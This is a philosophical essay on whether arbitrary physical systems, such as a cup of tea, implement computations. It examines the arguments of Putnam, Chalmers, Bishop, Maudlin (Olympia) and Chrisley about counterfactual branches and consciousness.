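Putnam had a defence against counterfactual requirements based on Lewis's analysis of causation. On that analysis, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a, which depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam thought similarity between worlds was even vaguer than the notion of computation it was supposed to clarify. Chrisley points out that Putnam's own account also uses possibilities, in the form of a system's "possible trajectories". Chalmers answers more directly that the strong conditional covers all or most of the situations in which the system is in the first state, however different from the actual one, so nobody has to rank them by similarity.

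### A clock and a scratch

The strong conditional may not exclude the tea, because Chalmers himself shows how easily an object can satisfy it. Bishop's counter already satisfies it for the transitions on a single run. A milometer at 000041, for example, goes to 000042 after another mile whether or not it is raining. In his 2002 papers, Bishop says that the counter's transitions carry "full modal force", because being in one state itself forces the machine into the next. When he replaces the counter with tea, he can say only that the initial state and the surroundings together force the transition. In a footnote, he acknowledges Chalmers's view that an object needs a natural clock to go through its states reliably, and quotes Chalmers's concession that most physical systems probably have one.

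Chalmers calls part of a system a "clock" if it reliably goes through a series of states whatever the surroundings, and a "dial" if it stays wherever somebody sets it. Any physical system that contains both implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. This result is much stronger than a match with one run, because it also covers the states that the automaton doesn't visit on that run.

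To see how this works, take an automaton with five states and the following table:

A → B, B → A, C → D, D → E, E → A

If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever and never reaches C, D or E. We write [i, j] for the state of the object when its clock is at i and its dial is at j. With the dial at 1, we label the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on. We then choose a state we haven't used yet, such as C, and start a new series from it with the dial at 2.

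| Clock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | A | B |

Each of the five states now corresponds to a group of physical states. The group for A is [1,1], [3,1], [5,1] and [4,2]. If the object is in a state labelled E, such as [3,2], it doesn't matter how it got there. The clock moves to 4, the dial stays at 2, and the object enters [4,2], which is labelled A, as the table requires.

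The general proof has the same form. Start each dial position j with some state of the automaton, and call the label of a physical state L. Then define each later label by

L[i+1, j] = the state that follows L[i, j] in the table

If the object is in [i, j], its clock takes it to [i+1, j], and by definition that state has the right label. If any of the automaton's states are still missing, use another dial position. An automaton with n states never needs more than n positions, so the procedure comes to an end. (Chalmers's text starts the third series at [3,1], which already belongs to the first series. He presumably means [1,3].)

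The only remaining problem is that nothing comes after the clock's last position. Chalmers avoids this by assuming that the clock never runs out, and he joins infinitely many physical states with "or" where necessary. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain infinite clocks.

Temperature is a poor clock because of draughts, but the tea may contain a better one. Chalmers suggests radioactive decay as a source of reliable sequences. Tea contains potassium, and roughly one potassium atom in 8,500 is radioactive, so a few atoms in the cup decay every second. The number that have decayed since noon only goes up, and draughts don't affect it. With this count as its clock and a scratch on the cup as its dial, the tea would satisfy the strong conditionals for any automaton without inputs, provided the automaton's table doesn't specify how long each step takes.

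According to standard quantum physics, the laws of nature don't determine when an atom will decay. So the order of the decay count is reliable even though its timing is undetermined. The temperature, by contrast, was fully determined but not reliable. Bishop uses the tea's predictability to support the claim that its transitions are modal, but the strong conditional depends on a reliable clock, which doesn't have to be deterministic.

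This does not worry Chalmers, who concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind because they can only follow one or more sequences of states that end in cycles. For a functionalist who agrees, the important question is how the tea would respond to different inputs, and neither the decaying atoms nor the scratch would help with that.

### Writing the mapping in advance

Bishop also uses determinism to answer Hofstadter. Hofstadter's 1981 commentary on Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* responds to the worry that, if programs can have minds, then stomachs, livers and car engines will have them too. Hofstadter asks why, if a churning stomach contains thought processes, the bubbles in a fizzy drink shouldn't encode Chopin's piano concerto in E minor, and the holes in a Swiss cheese encode the history of the United States, in Chinese as well as in English. He thinks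 the difficulty in all these cases is specifying the code without knowing in advance what one wants to read. He also says that no mapping that stays constant over time will reveal a "self-updating representational system" in a liver.

Bishop takes this as a complaint that the mapping can be written only after the program has run. He replied in 2002 that the timing is irrelevant, that a computer's voltages also mean nothing until somebody supplies a mapping, and that the robot could repeat its run on the same input. Because the robot is deterministic, its list of states is known before the second run begins.

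The tea, however, never returns to an earlier total state, so it needs a new mapping for the second run. If it cooled from 60.0°C to 59.5°C during the first run, it might cool from 57.0°C to 56.6°C during the second, and the old mapping has no labels for those temperatures. Bishop therefore needs the robot to be repeatable and the tea to be predictable. With a recording of the robot and a forecast from the Tea God, somebody could write the new mapping at 11:59, and the tea's states would match it from noon.

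This answers the charge that the mapping comes after the fact, but not Hofstadter's objection. He objects to any code whose author already knows what it is supposed to produce, and the author of the 11:59 mapping knows this. Someone with a recording of the Chopin concerto and a good enough forecast of the bubbles could also write a code in advance that turns the bubbles into the concerto.

On Chrisley's account, a computational description should let people predict what a system will do while the mapping stays fixed. Turing's table and a fixed labelling of the wheel's positions let anyone predict where the wheel will be in an hour, or what it will do if somebody puts the brake on. The tea's mapping does stay constant, as Hofstadter requires, but only because it covers a short list of states that its author obtained from a forecast. It doesn't cover the seventh interval, and to extend it the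 author would have to go back to the Tea God.

What the robot feels doesn't depend on what anybody knows, and neither should what the tea feels, if it feels anything. If a suitable mapping were enough to make the tea conscious, the tea would be conscious whether or not anyone had found the mapping, and whether or not its states were predictable. The repeated run therefore answers an objection about timing that a defender of the argument could have dismissed. The more serious objection is that the mapping contains all the information about the robot, and predicting the tea's states doesn't change that.

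### Would randomness change anything?

Functionalists don't regard determinism as sufficient for a mind. A falling stone is as deterministic as a robot, and if determinism were enough, Bishop wouldn't need a mapping. Chalmers explicitly rejects the view, which Bishop attributes to his opponents, that an appropriate series of modal transitions is enough. According to Chalmers, a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same series of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

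The argument doesn't require minds to escape determinism. Chalmers allows that a person's life might follow a single path, as some fatalists think, but says that the path would not completely describe the person, because the person would have responded differently if events had gone slightly differently. The same is true of a deterministic robot. Its state table has many branches, and determinism means only that each combination of state and input leads to one result. The robot runs "like clockwork", in Bishop's phrase, only when its input is fixed.

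On the usual functionalist view, a mind doesn't have to be deterministic either, since Putnam defined mental states with probabilistic automata. But some arguments against functionalism depend on determinism. Pruss imagines a mind and an exact duplicate, too far apart to affect each other. He pairs each part of the original with its twin and treats the pairs as the parts of a third system, which counts as broken if any two twins get out of step. If everything is deterministic, they never do, and the third system has the same functional organisation as the other two. Functionalism therefore seems to count three minds where there are only two.

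Pruss admits that the argument fails if some of the parts are random. Suppose one part goes to heads or tails with a chance of 1/2 each. The pair then goes to two heads with a chance of 1/4, goes to two tails with a chance of 1/4, and breaks with a chance of 1/2, so its table differs from the original's. A functionalist could therefore escape the argument by holding that every possible conscious mind contains something indeterministic. Pruss considers this a strong and controversial claim. It would have to hold for all possible minds, not only actual ones, and if quantum indeterminism is mere randomness, it is hard to see why a mind would need any.

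Randomness is less of a problem for Bishop's argument, because a robot that tosses coins still goes through a single list of states on each run. But his reply to Hofstadter no longer works as it stands. If the program makes ten genuinely random tosses during the minute, the second run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating them all. Bishop could record the tosses along with the sensor data and feed them back to the robot. Anyone who thought this made the second run less conscious would have to explain why consciousness depends on whether the results come from a coin or a recording.

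Randomness makes more difference to the claim that the tea implements the whole automaton. For a probabilistic table, the strong conditional becomes a statement about chances:

P(next state ∈ G₂) = p for every s ∈ G₁ and every b ∈ B

A deterministic cup of tea cannot satisfy this if p is 1/2, because once s and b are fixed, the chance of each next state is 0 or 1. One run can reproduce a sequence of heads and tails, but it doesn't give the tea a one-in-two chance of doing anything.

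Chrisley observes that Putnam's assumption of continuous fields seems to belong to classical physics, not quantum physics. If some events in the tea are genuinely random, the Tea God could not predict the tea's behaviour exactly, even with complete knowledge of its state and surroundings. Bishop could also no longer say that the initial state and the surroundings force every transition. The tea would still go through a series of states, though, and as long as none recurred, somebody could map them to the robot's list afterwards.

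A functionalist who required genuine chance for consciousness in order to exclude the tea would get the wrong result. The tea would pass because it contains potassium atoms that decay at random, while an ordinary digital robot would fail because its "random" numbers come from a deterministic formula.

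## Why does a program with inputs need more than a list of states?

A clock and a dial can implement any automaton without inputs. According to Chalmers, this shows only that such automata are the wrong formalism for describing a mind. Their paths never branch, and computer scientists rarely use them.

One worry about this reply is that some people receive almost no input. Chalmers considers someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed but still has a mind. He answers by drawing the boundary of the system further in, so that the inputs are stimulations of the optic nerve or the visual cortex. The person may receive none of these, or the same "null" input over and over, but their state would change in interesting ways if the stimulation came. So they implement an automaton with inputs even while nothing reaches them.

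### A rock that adds two and two

In the table of an automaton with inputs and outputs, each entry has the form (I, S) → (S′, O). If the automaton is in state S and receives input I, it goes to state S′ and produces output O. To implement it, on Chalmers's definition, a physical system needs a mapping f that covers inputs and outputs as well as states, and the following has to hold for every entry in the table:

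If f(s) = S and f(i) = I, then being in state s and receiving input i causes the system to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o with f(o) = O.

Turing's wheel has three states and two inputs, so anything that implements it must satisfy six of these conditionals.

Putnam accepted that a rock could not do this, but argued for the more limited claim that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then imply behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Bishop and Nasuto still quote this conclusion against functionalists.

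Bishop illustrates the idea with a rock that adds two and two. Somebody marks two 2s on one part of the rock and a 4 on another, and the rock's own microscopic changes supply the states in between. Bishop admits that crediting the rock with the sum is counterintuitive. The rock has the right input and output for one occasion, but its output doesn't depend on its input. If somebody changed the input marks to 2 and 3, the output mark would still be 4.

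Chalmers argues that Putnam's claim fails even for objects whose outputs depend on their inputs in the right way, because nothing in the construction makes the internal states respond to the input. A clock, for example, is reliable because nothing outside affects it, so it goes to the same next state whether the brake is on or off. This reliability let the count of decaying atoms implement automata without inputs, but it prevents the count from implementing Turing's wheel, whose next state depends on the brake.

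### 266 ticks of the brake

Joining more physical states with "or" no longer solves the problem, because two different series of inputs may bring an object to the same physical state even when the table requires different labels for them. Chalmers avoids this by supposing that the object enters a different physical state for every possible series of inputs. He calls the part that does this an input memory. A strip of paper that gains one mark for each input would be enough.

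Suppose such a strip records whether Turing's wheel is braked at each tick, and the wheel starts at q1. After two ticks there are four possible strips, and we label each with the state the wheel would have reached.

| Marks on the strip | off, off | off, on | on, off | on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | q3 | q2 | q2 | q1 |

The next input adds a mark, and we label the longer strip in the same way. Whatever the brake does, the strip goes from one correctly labelled state to another, so it satisfies the strong conditionals for the wheel's internal states.

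After k ticks there are 2^k possible strips, one for each way of working the brake, so after 266 ticks there are again more than 10^80. The wheel still needs only three positions because it keeps returning to them. Its position depends only on the remainder when we divide the number of ticks with the brake off by three. Histories with the same remainder leave the wheel in the same position, and from then on it makes no difference which of them occurred.

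The tea never repeats a state, so its mapping needs new entries at every tick. Different histories of braking can leave the wheel in the same state, but not the tea, so a mapping that allowed for every way of working the brake would need a separate entry for each history.

A physical system can have more than 10^80 possible states. A strip with 266 marks has that many, and so does a row of 266 coins. Each tick doubles the number of possible states but adds only one mark to the strip.

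Chalmers therefore has to accept some strange implementations. He describes one automaton that always outputs 0, and another that works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Their outputs depend on their inputs in the same way, so a box that always outputs 0 would also implement the prime-checker if it had an input memory and a dial, even though it never checks whether a number is prime. Likewise, any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automaton if each carried a video camera and a dial.

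This doesn't support the claim that the tea could be conscious, because the tea doesn't behave like a robot. But it brings functionalism uncomfortably close to behaviourism, and Chalmers gives another argument to the same effect. Any two automata with the same input–output behaviour also implement a common simpler one. For the prime-checker and the box, this simpler automaton has a single state and always outputs 0. If a system's mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton that accounts for its behaviour, then systems that behave alike must have the same mental properties. A functionalist can reject that principle or, as Chalmers does, use a different kind of automaton.

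### Automata with parts

So far each state has been a single label with no internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, the total state is a list of values, one for each component. Each component has its own rule for updating its value, and the rule can refer to the input and to any of the other components. This is a natural way to describe computers and brains, because their states are made up of the states of many parts, which are memory cells in a computer and neurons in a brain.

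For a small example, take three lamps that count the presses of a button in binary. Lamp F stands for four, T for two and U for one, and each is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). At each tick, the input is either a press or no press. The rules are:

- U changes if there is a press.
- T changes if there is a press and U = 1.
- F changes if there is a press, U = 1 and T = 1.

If we write the state as [F, T, U], then three is [0, 1, 1]. Another press changes all three lamps and gives [1, 0, 0], which is four. A press at seven, [1, 1, 1], takes the lamps back to zero.

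A wheel with eight positions that moves one notch per press also counts from zero to seven, but it has no separate parts corresponding to the lamps. We could define "T is on" to mean that the wheel is at 2, 3, 6 or 7. Chalmers excludes descriptions like this by requiring each component to correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. He shows that without some such requirement, anything that implemented the eight-state automaton would also implement the one with three components.

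Strips of paper can't imitate the lamps if each lamp's strip records only that lamp's starting value and the presses. Suppose the strip for F starts at 0 and records one press. F should now be 1 if T and U were both 1 beforehand, but 0 if they were both 0. The strip is the same in both cases, so labelling it either 0 or 1 would be wrong in one of them.

Each strip therefore has to carry information about the other two. In the most straightforward version, every strip copies the full contents of all three at each step and adds the new input. Ignoring the added inputs, a strip that starts with length L has this length after t steps:

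3^t × L

After 100 steps, a strip is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. If it began with one character, and each character took up one atom, it would need more than 10^80 atoms by step 168. With n components, the size grows by a factor of n at each step, so a system with a billion components would pass 10^80 atoms in nine steps. Chalmers says that for an automaton complex enough to be the basis of a mind, the imitation would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of a brain's life.

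| Kind of automaton | What a trivial implementation needs | Growth over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs | A clock and a dial | The clock advances 100 times |
| Inputs and outputs | An input memory, a dial and the right behaviour | 100 more marks |
| Three components | A record of all three in each component | Each record becomes 3^100 times as long |

Bishop misreports Chalmers's calculation, and repeats the mistake in 2009. In both places he writes that even the most trivial finite-state automaton with input and output would soon need a physical system with more states than there are atoms in the universe. Chalmers's calculation is about combinatorial-state automata and measures the size of the system, not its number of states. Turing's wheel is a trivial automaton with input and output, and even the paper imitation of it needs only one more mark per tick. The mistake makes ordinary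 automata seem harder to implement trivially than they are.

Chalmers admits that his definition of implementing a combinatorial-state automaton would count the enormous system of strips as an implementation. He thinks this is wrong, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) argues that the account still fails to block the triviality arguments. *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* (Brown, 2012) suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones they were supposed to avoid. If so, Chalmers can no longer describe the paralysed person by appealing to what each neuron would do if the others were in different states. He would have to rely instead on the possible inputs to the optic nerve or the cortex.

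### What one run leaves out

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop avoids this growth in size by requiring a match with only one trace. Bishop and Nasuto drop this restriction in their 2026 version and assume that any physical system can be interpreted as implementing a given computation over a finite period. Chalmers's reply applies directly to that broader claim, so the 2002 version is stronger.

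In 2009, Bishop expresses the effect of fixing the input in symbols. With input, the next state depends on both the present state and the input, f(Q, I) ⇒ Q′. Once we know the input, he says, this becomes f(Q) ⇒ Q′. That is correct if the input never changes, and in both of his examples the brake stays in one position throughout. It isn't correct in general. With the brake on for the first tick and off afterwards, Turing's wheel produces this trace:

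q1, q1, q2, q3, q1, q2

Here q1 is followed once by q1 and twice by q2. In a deterministic machine without inputs, each state always has the same successor, so no such machine with only these three states could produce the trace. A machine with four states could, if we split q1 into a starting state q1a and a later state q1b:

q1a → q1b → q2 → q3 → q1b

But this is a different machine, with an extra state where the wheel has a brake.

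The tea's mapping for this run labels S1, S2 and S5 as q1. S1 leads to another state labelled q1, while S2 and S5 lead to states labelled q2. In the wheel, what follows q1 depends on whether the brake is on. Nothing in the tea corresponds to the brake, and the successors differ only because somebody wrote the labels to fit the run. The run also uses only four of the six entries in the wheel's table, so neither the run nor the mapping shows what happens when the brake is on in q2 or q3.

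If a robot keeps a running record in its memory, no entry in its list of states occurs twice, so the list avoids this conflict. But the list still leaves out what the robot would have done with any other input.

Giving the automaton parts doesn't stop the tea from matching a single run. We could divide the tea into three regions, each with its own series of non-repeating states, and map one region to each lamp's record. The three regions would then match the lamps at every step. But they would not satisfy the rules connecting the lamps, because a change in the region for U would not make the region for T behave as the table requires. A functionalist who relies on combinatorial-state automata still has to explain why matching the run is not enough.

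### Recognising a string

Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing and mathematics at Keele, raised an objection of this kind in conversation with Bishop. He imagined an automaton that recognises a simple language, meaning that it determines whether a string of symbols belongs to a certain set. Suppose it also enters one phenomenal state when the string belongs to the set and a different one when it doesn't. According to Fletcher, going through the right states once doesn't amount to recognising the string, because recognition also depends on what the automaton would have done with other strings.

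For example, take a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It starts in the state Even and switches between Even and Odd whenever it receives a 1. We map the tea to the machine's run on the string 11, then ask what would have happened if the string had been 10.

| String | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|
| States of the machine | Even, Odd, Even | Even, Odd, Odd |
| Labels of the tea's states | Even, Odd, Even | Even, Odd, Even |

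The machine accepts 11 and rejects 10. The tea ends in a state labelled Even in both cases, because the string has no effect on it. It would be odd to say that the tea had recognised 11 when it would have ended in the same state for any other two-symbol string.

Bishop replies that Fletcher has confused recognising a string with having an experience. He leaves open whether a system must be able to respond correctly to other inputs to understand a language, but he denies that it must to have phenomenal states. He could give the same reply to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which argues that relabelling a wall's states doesn't give it independent outputs in response to different inputs, and that the wall's intelligence is therefore close to zero. Bishop needs to claim only that the wall would have experiences if computational functionalism were true, not that it is intelligent.

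A functionalist will say that this reply assumes what Bishop set out to prove. Functionalists define pain, too, partly by what it would lead to in various circumstances, just as the state Odd is defined by what the machine would do on receiving a 1 or a 0. If recognition is functional and experience isn't, functionalism about experience is already false. A reductio should derive an absurd conclusion from premises the other side accepts, and functionalists don't accept that experience isn't functional.

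Bishop can answer that the distinction is ordinary and doesn't presuppose any theory of mind. Recognising strings is an ability, which someone can have while asleep, whereas a headache is an event at a particular time. It seems natural that an ability should depend on what would happen in other circumstances, and that an event should depend only on what actually happens.

But this isn't true of every kind of event. Moving a chess piece takes a second, but whether the move is checkmate depends on whether the other player has a legal way out, even one that nobody will ever play. A functionalist can likewise say that a physical event in a robot is a pain only if the robot would have reacted suitably in other circumstances. Bishop will probably find the comparison unconvincing, since checkmate, unlike the pain of a headache, depends on the rules of a game.

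His better answer is a separate argument for the disputed premise that deleting branches a robot never takes could not change what it feels. If that argument works, it proves more than he needs. Chalmers says that conditionals about what a system would do are "constitutive of computational organization". If experience doesn't depend on them, then it doesn't depend on computation in Chalmers's sense, and a critic of computational functionalism could reach that conclusion without mentioning the tea.

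## Can branches that are never taken affect experience?

Bishop must give functionalists a reason to think that what a robot would have done with other inputs makes no difference to what it feels on a given run. He takes much of that reason from Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), which argues against computational theories of consciousness without relying on rocks, tea or freely chosen mappings.

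Maudlin starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam had a toothache at 12:05, it is natural to suppose that the toothache depended on what Sam's brain was doing at 12:05. Some direct evidence supports this, since stimulating part of a brain can immediately produce a pain or a visual experience. Maudlin generalises the idea into the supervenience thesis that Bishop later borrowed, on which the same physical activity goes with the same experiences, if any. Maudlin needs only a modest consequence of this thesis, that an inert object nearby won't start or end a system's experience if it never interacts with the system.

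He then sets out two claims that he thinks any computational theory has to make:

- Sufficiency: for each kind of experience, there is some program and some run of it such that any machine carrying out that run has the experience.
- Necessity: a system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

Maudlin argues that the sufficiency claim, the necessity claim and the supervenience thesis cannot all be true. Giving up the necessity claim would mean allowing that something with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, so computation would not be essential to consciousness.

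### Olympia

Maudlin asks how little physical activity a machine needs to run the right program. He begins with Klara, an ordinary Turing machine, which moves between memory locations and reads or changes one at a time. It could be made of any material, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, with a row of water troughs for memory. Each trough is either full or empty. According to the computationalist, Klara has a toothache on one particular run.

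Maudlin notes which troughs Klara visits on that run and rearranges them into a line in the order of the visits. Where Klara comes back to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and drain together. A much simpler machine can now do Klara's work. It is an arm that travels along the line, pouring water into some troughs, knocking out the plugs of others and leaving the rest alone. By the end, every trough is as Klara would have left it. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin concludes that it isn't processing information, so by the necessity claim it cannot have a toothache.

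He then puts a float in each trough, latched at the level the water should have when the arm gets there. The arm releases the latch as it passes. The float stays put unless the water is at a different level, in which case the float moves and a chain pulls a block of wood out of the gears of a spare copy of Klara, frozen in the state Klara would have reached by that step. The spare copy takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. Whatever the troughs contain, Olympia does what Klara would do, so it satisfies every counterfactual in the program. By the sufficiency claim, Olympia has a toothache on the chosen run.

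On that run, however, no float moves and no chain tightens. The spare copies of Klara stand still from beginning to end.

A small Olympia for Turing's wheel would work in the same way. An arm reproduces six states with the brake off by sliding past six marks, labelled q1, q2, q3, q1, q2 and q3, and lighting the lamp at the third and sixth. Beside each mark is a spare wheel, jammed in the position with the same label. Putting the brake on stops the arm, and the spare wheel beside it takes over. A seventh wheel takes over if the arm reaches the end. The device follows Turing's whole table only when the spare wheels are in place. Removing them leaves just a lamp on a timer, but the arm still does the same thing as long as nobody touches the brake.

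To state the contradiction, let A be the physical activity during the chosen run and E the experience that goes with it.

Supervenience: if A is the same, E is the same

Sufficiency: with the spare copies connected, E is a toothache

Necessity: with the spare copies disconnected, E is nothing

Construction: A is the same whether or not the spare copies are connected

A computationalist might reply that the two activities differ simply because different counterfactuals are true of them. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. A ball launched in a certain way always follows the same path. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the same launch still sends it along that path, for the same physical reasons. Removing the pins changes what would happen on a different launch, but it changes nothing about the ball's actual journey.

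He also describes two ways of disabling the spare copies without removing them. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if the wooden block ever came out. Or the chains could rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. According to the computationalist, the toothache stops when the metal goes in or the chains become too weak, although the arm goes on exactly as before. A computationalist could reply that the chains needn't all fail at once, and that each failure removes Olympia's response to only one unexpected trough, so perhaps the toothache fades gradually, but the cause would still be rust on chains that nothing ever pulls.

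Maudlin thinks computationalists can only hope to save their view by giving up supervenience, since they need both the other claims, and he argues that giving it up has serious drawbacks. Suppose researchers could record every neuron in a brain, and two recordings matched exactly. They would infer that the person had the same experience both times. But if someone had cut a connection between the two recordings, and that connection played no part in either, a computationalist would have to wonder whether the person was conscious the second time.

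This example is less damaging than Olympia. Cutting one idle connection removes very few of the things a brain could have done, and a computationalist can say that such a small change makes at most a small difference to experience. The right comparison for a disconnected Olympia is a brain that could only have done what it did, and it is much less clear what the researchers should infer in that case.

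### Deleting the robot's branches

Bishop's own argument uses a robot instead of troughs. The robot, R1, runs a program that a functionalist considers sufficient for experience, and it looks at a red square that never leaves its view. At each branch point, the program would do one thing if the input were red and something else if it were not. Because the input is always red, the robot never uses the alternatives. Bishop deletes them one by one until every branch point is a simple step to the next state. The resulting robot, R2, goes through the same states in a fixed sequence and still reports a red square.

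With the brake off, Turing's wheel uses only three of the six entries in its table. If we delete the entry for q1 with the brake on, the brake no longer stops the wheel in that position. If we also delete the other two unused entries, the brake has no effect in any position, but the wheel still turns as it did before when the brake is off.

Suppose that R1 experiences vivid red and R2 experiences nothing. The experience must then either vanish at a single deletion or fade gradually along the series. Bishop finds it incredible that removing one instruction could end the robot's experience entirely. He thinks fading is no better, because neighbouring robots in the series differ only in a sequence of states that neither of them enters. In the 2004 paper, he adds that if deleting unused code could dim an experience, adding unused nonsense could affect it too. That doesn't follow, because functionalists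 think unused code matters only if it would have produced suitable responses to other inputs, and nonsense wouldn't.

The argument is modelled on the fading qualia argument, which Chalmers used in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to defend functionalism. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. As Mogensen sets out the argument in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the series ends with a robot that has the same fine-grained functional organisation as the original person. If the robot felt nothing, somebody in the middle of the series could be watching a basketball game, insisting that the players' uniforms were bright red, while experiencing only a tepid pink. This person would be thinking as clearly as ever but be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds that implausible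 and concludes that the experience doesn't fade. Mogensen notes that Chalmers once preferred his companion argument about "dancing" qualia but now considers the fading qualia argument stronger.

In 2001, Chalmers told Bishop that the analogy fails. Chalmers's series keeps the functional organisation the same, while Bishop's changes it at every step. By the end of Bishop's series, R2 is no longer sensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy".

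This difference matters because the original argument relies on the person in the middle being a competent judge of their own experience. R2 would report a red square even if somebody held up a blue one, so its report is poor evidence of what it experiences, and it would not be strange for the two to differ. Robots near the beginning of the series are better judges, but they have lost very little, so a functionalist can say that their experience has hardly faded.

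Bishop responds by imagining a fault in R1. The robot's program reads the camera image from a memory called a frame store. If the link from the camera fails and the frame store permanently contains a red square, R1 will report red whatever is in front of it. But the program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so Bishop argues that the robot's experience is also unchanged, like a person's hallucination of red. He concludes that a loss of sensitivity to input cannot by itself make any difference.

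A functionalist can agree about the broken robot, R1, and still disagree about R2, because the damage to R1 is outside its program. If somebody wrote a blue square into the frame store, R1 would report blue, but R2 would still report red. As with Chalmers's paralysed person, we can draw R1's boundary further in and find an input that it would respond to. However far in we draw R2's boundary, we won't find such an input.

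### Robots A to D

Chrisley found a different gap in Bishop's argument and presented it in Tucson in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006). As Bishop reports the objection, R1 tests its input at each branch point and then jumps to the appropriate instructions. Once the branch that is never taken is deleted, the altered robot jumps without testing its input. The two robots therefore do physically different things on the actual run, and the supervenience thesis applies only to systems that do the same things physically.

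In 2009, Bishop responded to this with a new argument, meant to show that carrying out a test cannot affect experience if the result is already fixed. He describes four robots, each with a red card in view and a memory location for its sensor's reading. The location contains 255 for red light and 0 for darkness. All four run the same short program, which loads the number and does one thing if it is 0 and another if it is not.

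| Robot | Why the memory location contains 255 |
|---|---|
| A | A working sensor responds to the light that falls on it |
| B | A red light shines permanently on a working sensor |
| C | The sensor is faulty and always registers red |
| D | The circuit stores 255 whatever the sensor registers |

Bishop argues that if A experiences red, B must too, since its sensor works and would register a different colour if one were there. The program cannot distinguish a working sensor from a faulty one, so C must also experience red, and so must D. An optimising compiler translates source code into machine instructions and tries to make them faster. Bishop says it would replace D's test with an unconditional jump, because the result never varies. If D's experience then differed from A's, what a robot felt would depend on which compiler its engineer had used. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes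 that Chrisley's objection fails.

The example of the four robots isn't enough to answer Chrisley, because all four carry out the test. They differ only in where the number comes from, as in the broken camera example. The reply therefore depends on whether a compiler preserves a computation or only its result.

Compilers can change a program's steps as long as the program still does what it should. Given code that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100, a compiler may work out the total in advance, so that the finished program contains only 5050 and does no adding. A functionalist who thinks only inputs and outputs matter can ignore the change, but one who thinks the algorithm matters can say that it might alter the experience. Bishop can't easily call this absurd, because he grants functionalists, for the sake of argument, that particular series of computational states produce particular experiences,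 and removing the test alters the series.

Bishop also deletes more than a compiler would. In one of his examples, the program checks whether 11 is greater than 10, and the compiler drops the check because the answer is always yes. In another, the compiler drops a check on a variable only if the code guarantees that the variable will exceed 10 on every possible execution. These optimisations preserve the program's response to every input it could receive, and functionalists never claimed that impossible branches matter. But the deletions that turn R1 into R2 remove R1's responses to blue and green squares, which it could easily have encountered.

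It is also unclear where the compiler would get its information about D. All four robots run the same program, which doesn't specify that the location always contains 255. If the compiler removed the test based on the program alone, it would remove it from A as well, and A would go wrong in the dark. Somebody has to supply the compiler with a description of D's circuit, and it is then compiling for a machine on which the other branch is impossible.

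Bishop is right that it is hard to believe a robot's experience could depend on whether it makes one more comparison whose result is already fixed. But a functionalist doesn't have to believe this. Experience could depend on the tests without depending on any single one, just as a heap of sand needs grains but no single grain makes the difference between a heap and something less. Once all the tests are gone, nothing R2 does depends on what is in its frame store, and it is fair to ask in what sense it still sees the square.

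### The physical basis of an unused branch

Bishop's more serious objection, in *Dancing with Pixies*, is that sections of a program that never run could affect experience only through non-physical interactions, which would be "a form of dualism".

Chrisley denies this. He argues that computational states that differ in their counterfactual properties must also differ in some of their actual properties. A disposition such as fragility has a physical basis even when nothing triggers it. An ordinary wine glass sitting on a shelf is more fragile than a toughened one beside it because the two differ in structure. In the same way, R1's unused branches are stored instructions, and deleting them changes the physical state of its memory.

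So there are two principles that Bishop's accusation runs together:

Physicalism: the same total physical state goes with the same experience

Supervenience thesis: the same physical activity goes with the same experience

Someone who thinks that R1 and R2 differ in experience rejects at most the supervenience thesis. This functionalist position may be implausible, but it isn't dualism, because the counterfactuals depend on the entire physical state of the system, as Maudlin himself says. In his pinball example, removing distant pins changes the table's physical state but not the ball's activity.

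Chrisley also says that Bishop's argument proves too much, because if it were sound, computational states could not explain anything, even in computing. Suppose we remove every part of a pocket calculator that it doesn't use to work out 6 × 7. It still shows 42 for 6 × 7, but now it also shows 42 for 8 × 9. If the parts it doesn't use in a calculation have no bearing on whether it is multiplying, then the complete calculator was no more multiplying 6 by 7 than the stripped one is.

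In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013), Mark Muhlestein replies to an objection of this sort. Everyone agrees that 42 appears in either case, and the question is whether anything else is produced with it. He imagines people who believe that multiplying 6 by 7 also produces a wonderful phenomenon called "LUE-ness". They would have reason to worry if they couldn't say when a calculator was really multiplying. The reply works for anyone who thinks a computation generates experience as something extra. Functionalists, however, think experience is part of what the system is doing, so for them the comparison with multiplication is fair.

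The physical basis of an unused branch doesn't fully explain why the branch should affect what a robot feels now. Chrisley offers an explanation for the case of vision. On the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, seeing something involves expecting how the view would change if one moved. Chrisley treats such an expectation as a disposition to produce the computational state that corresponds to the new sensation. If he is right, part of the experience of seeing the red square is being ready for how it would look from further to the left, so deleting the robot's response to moving left would remove part of the experience. This explanation works well for a red square, which has a location in space, but less obviously for a toothache.

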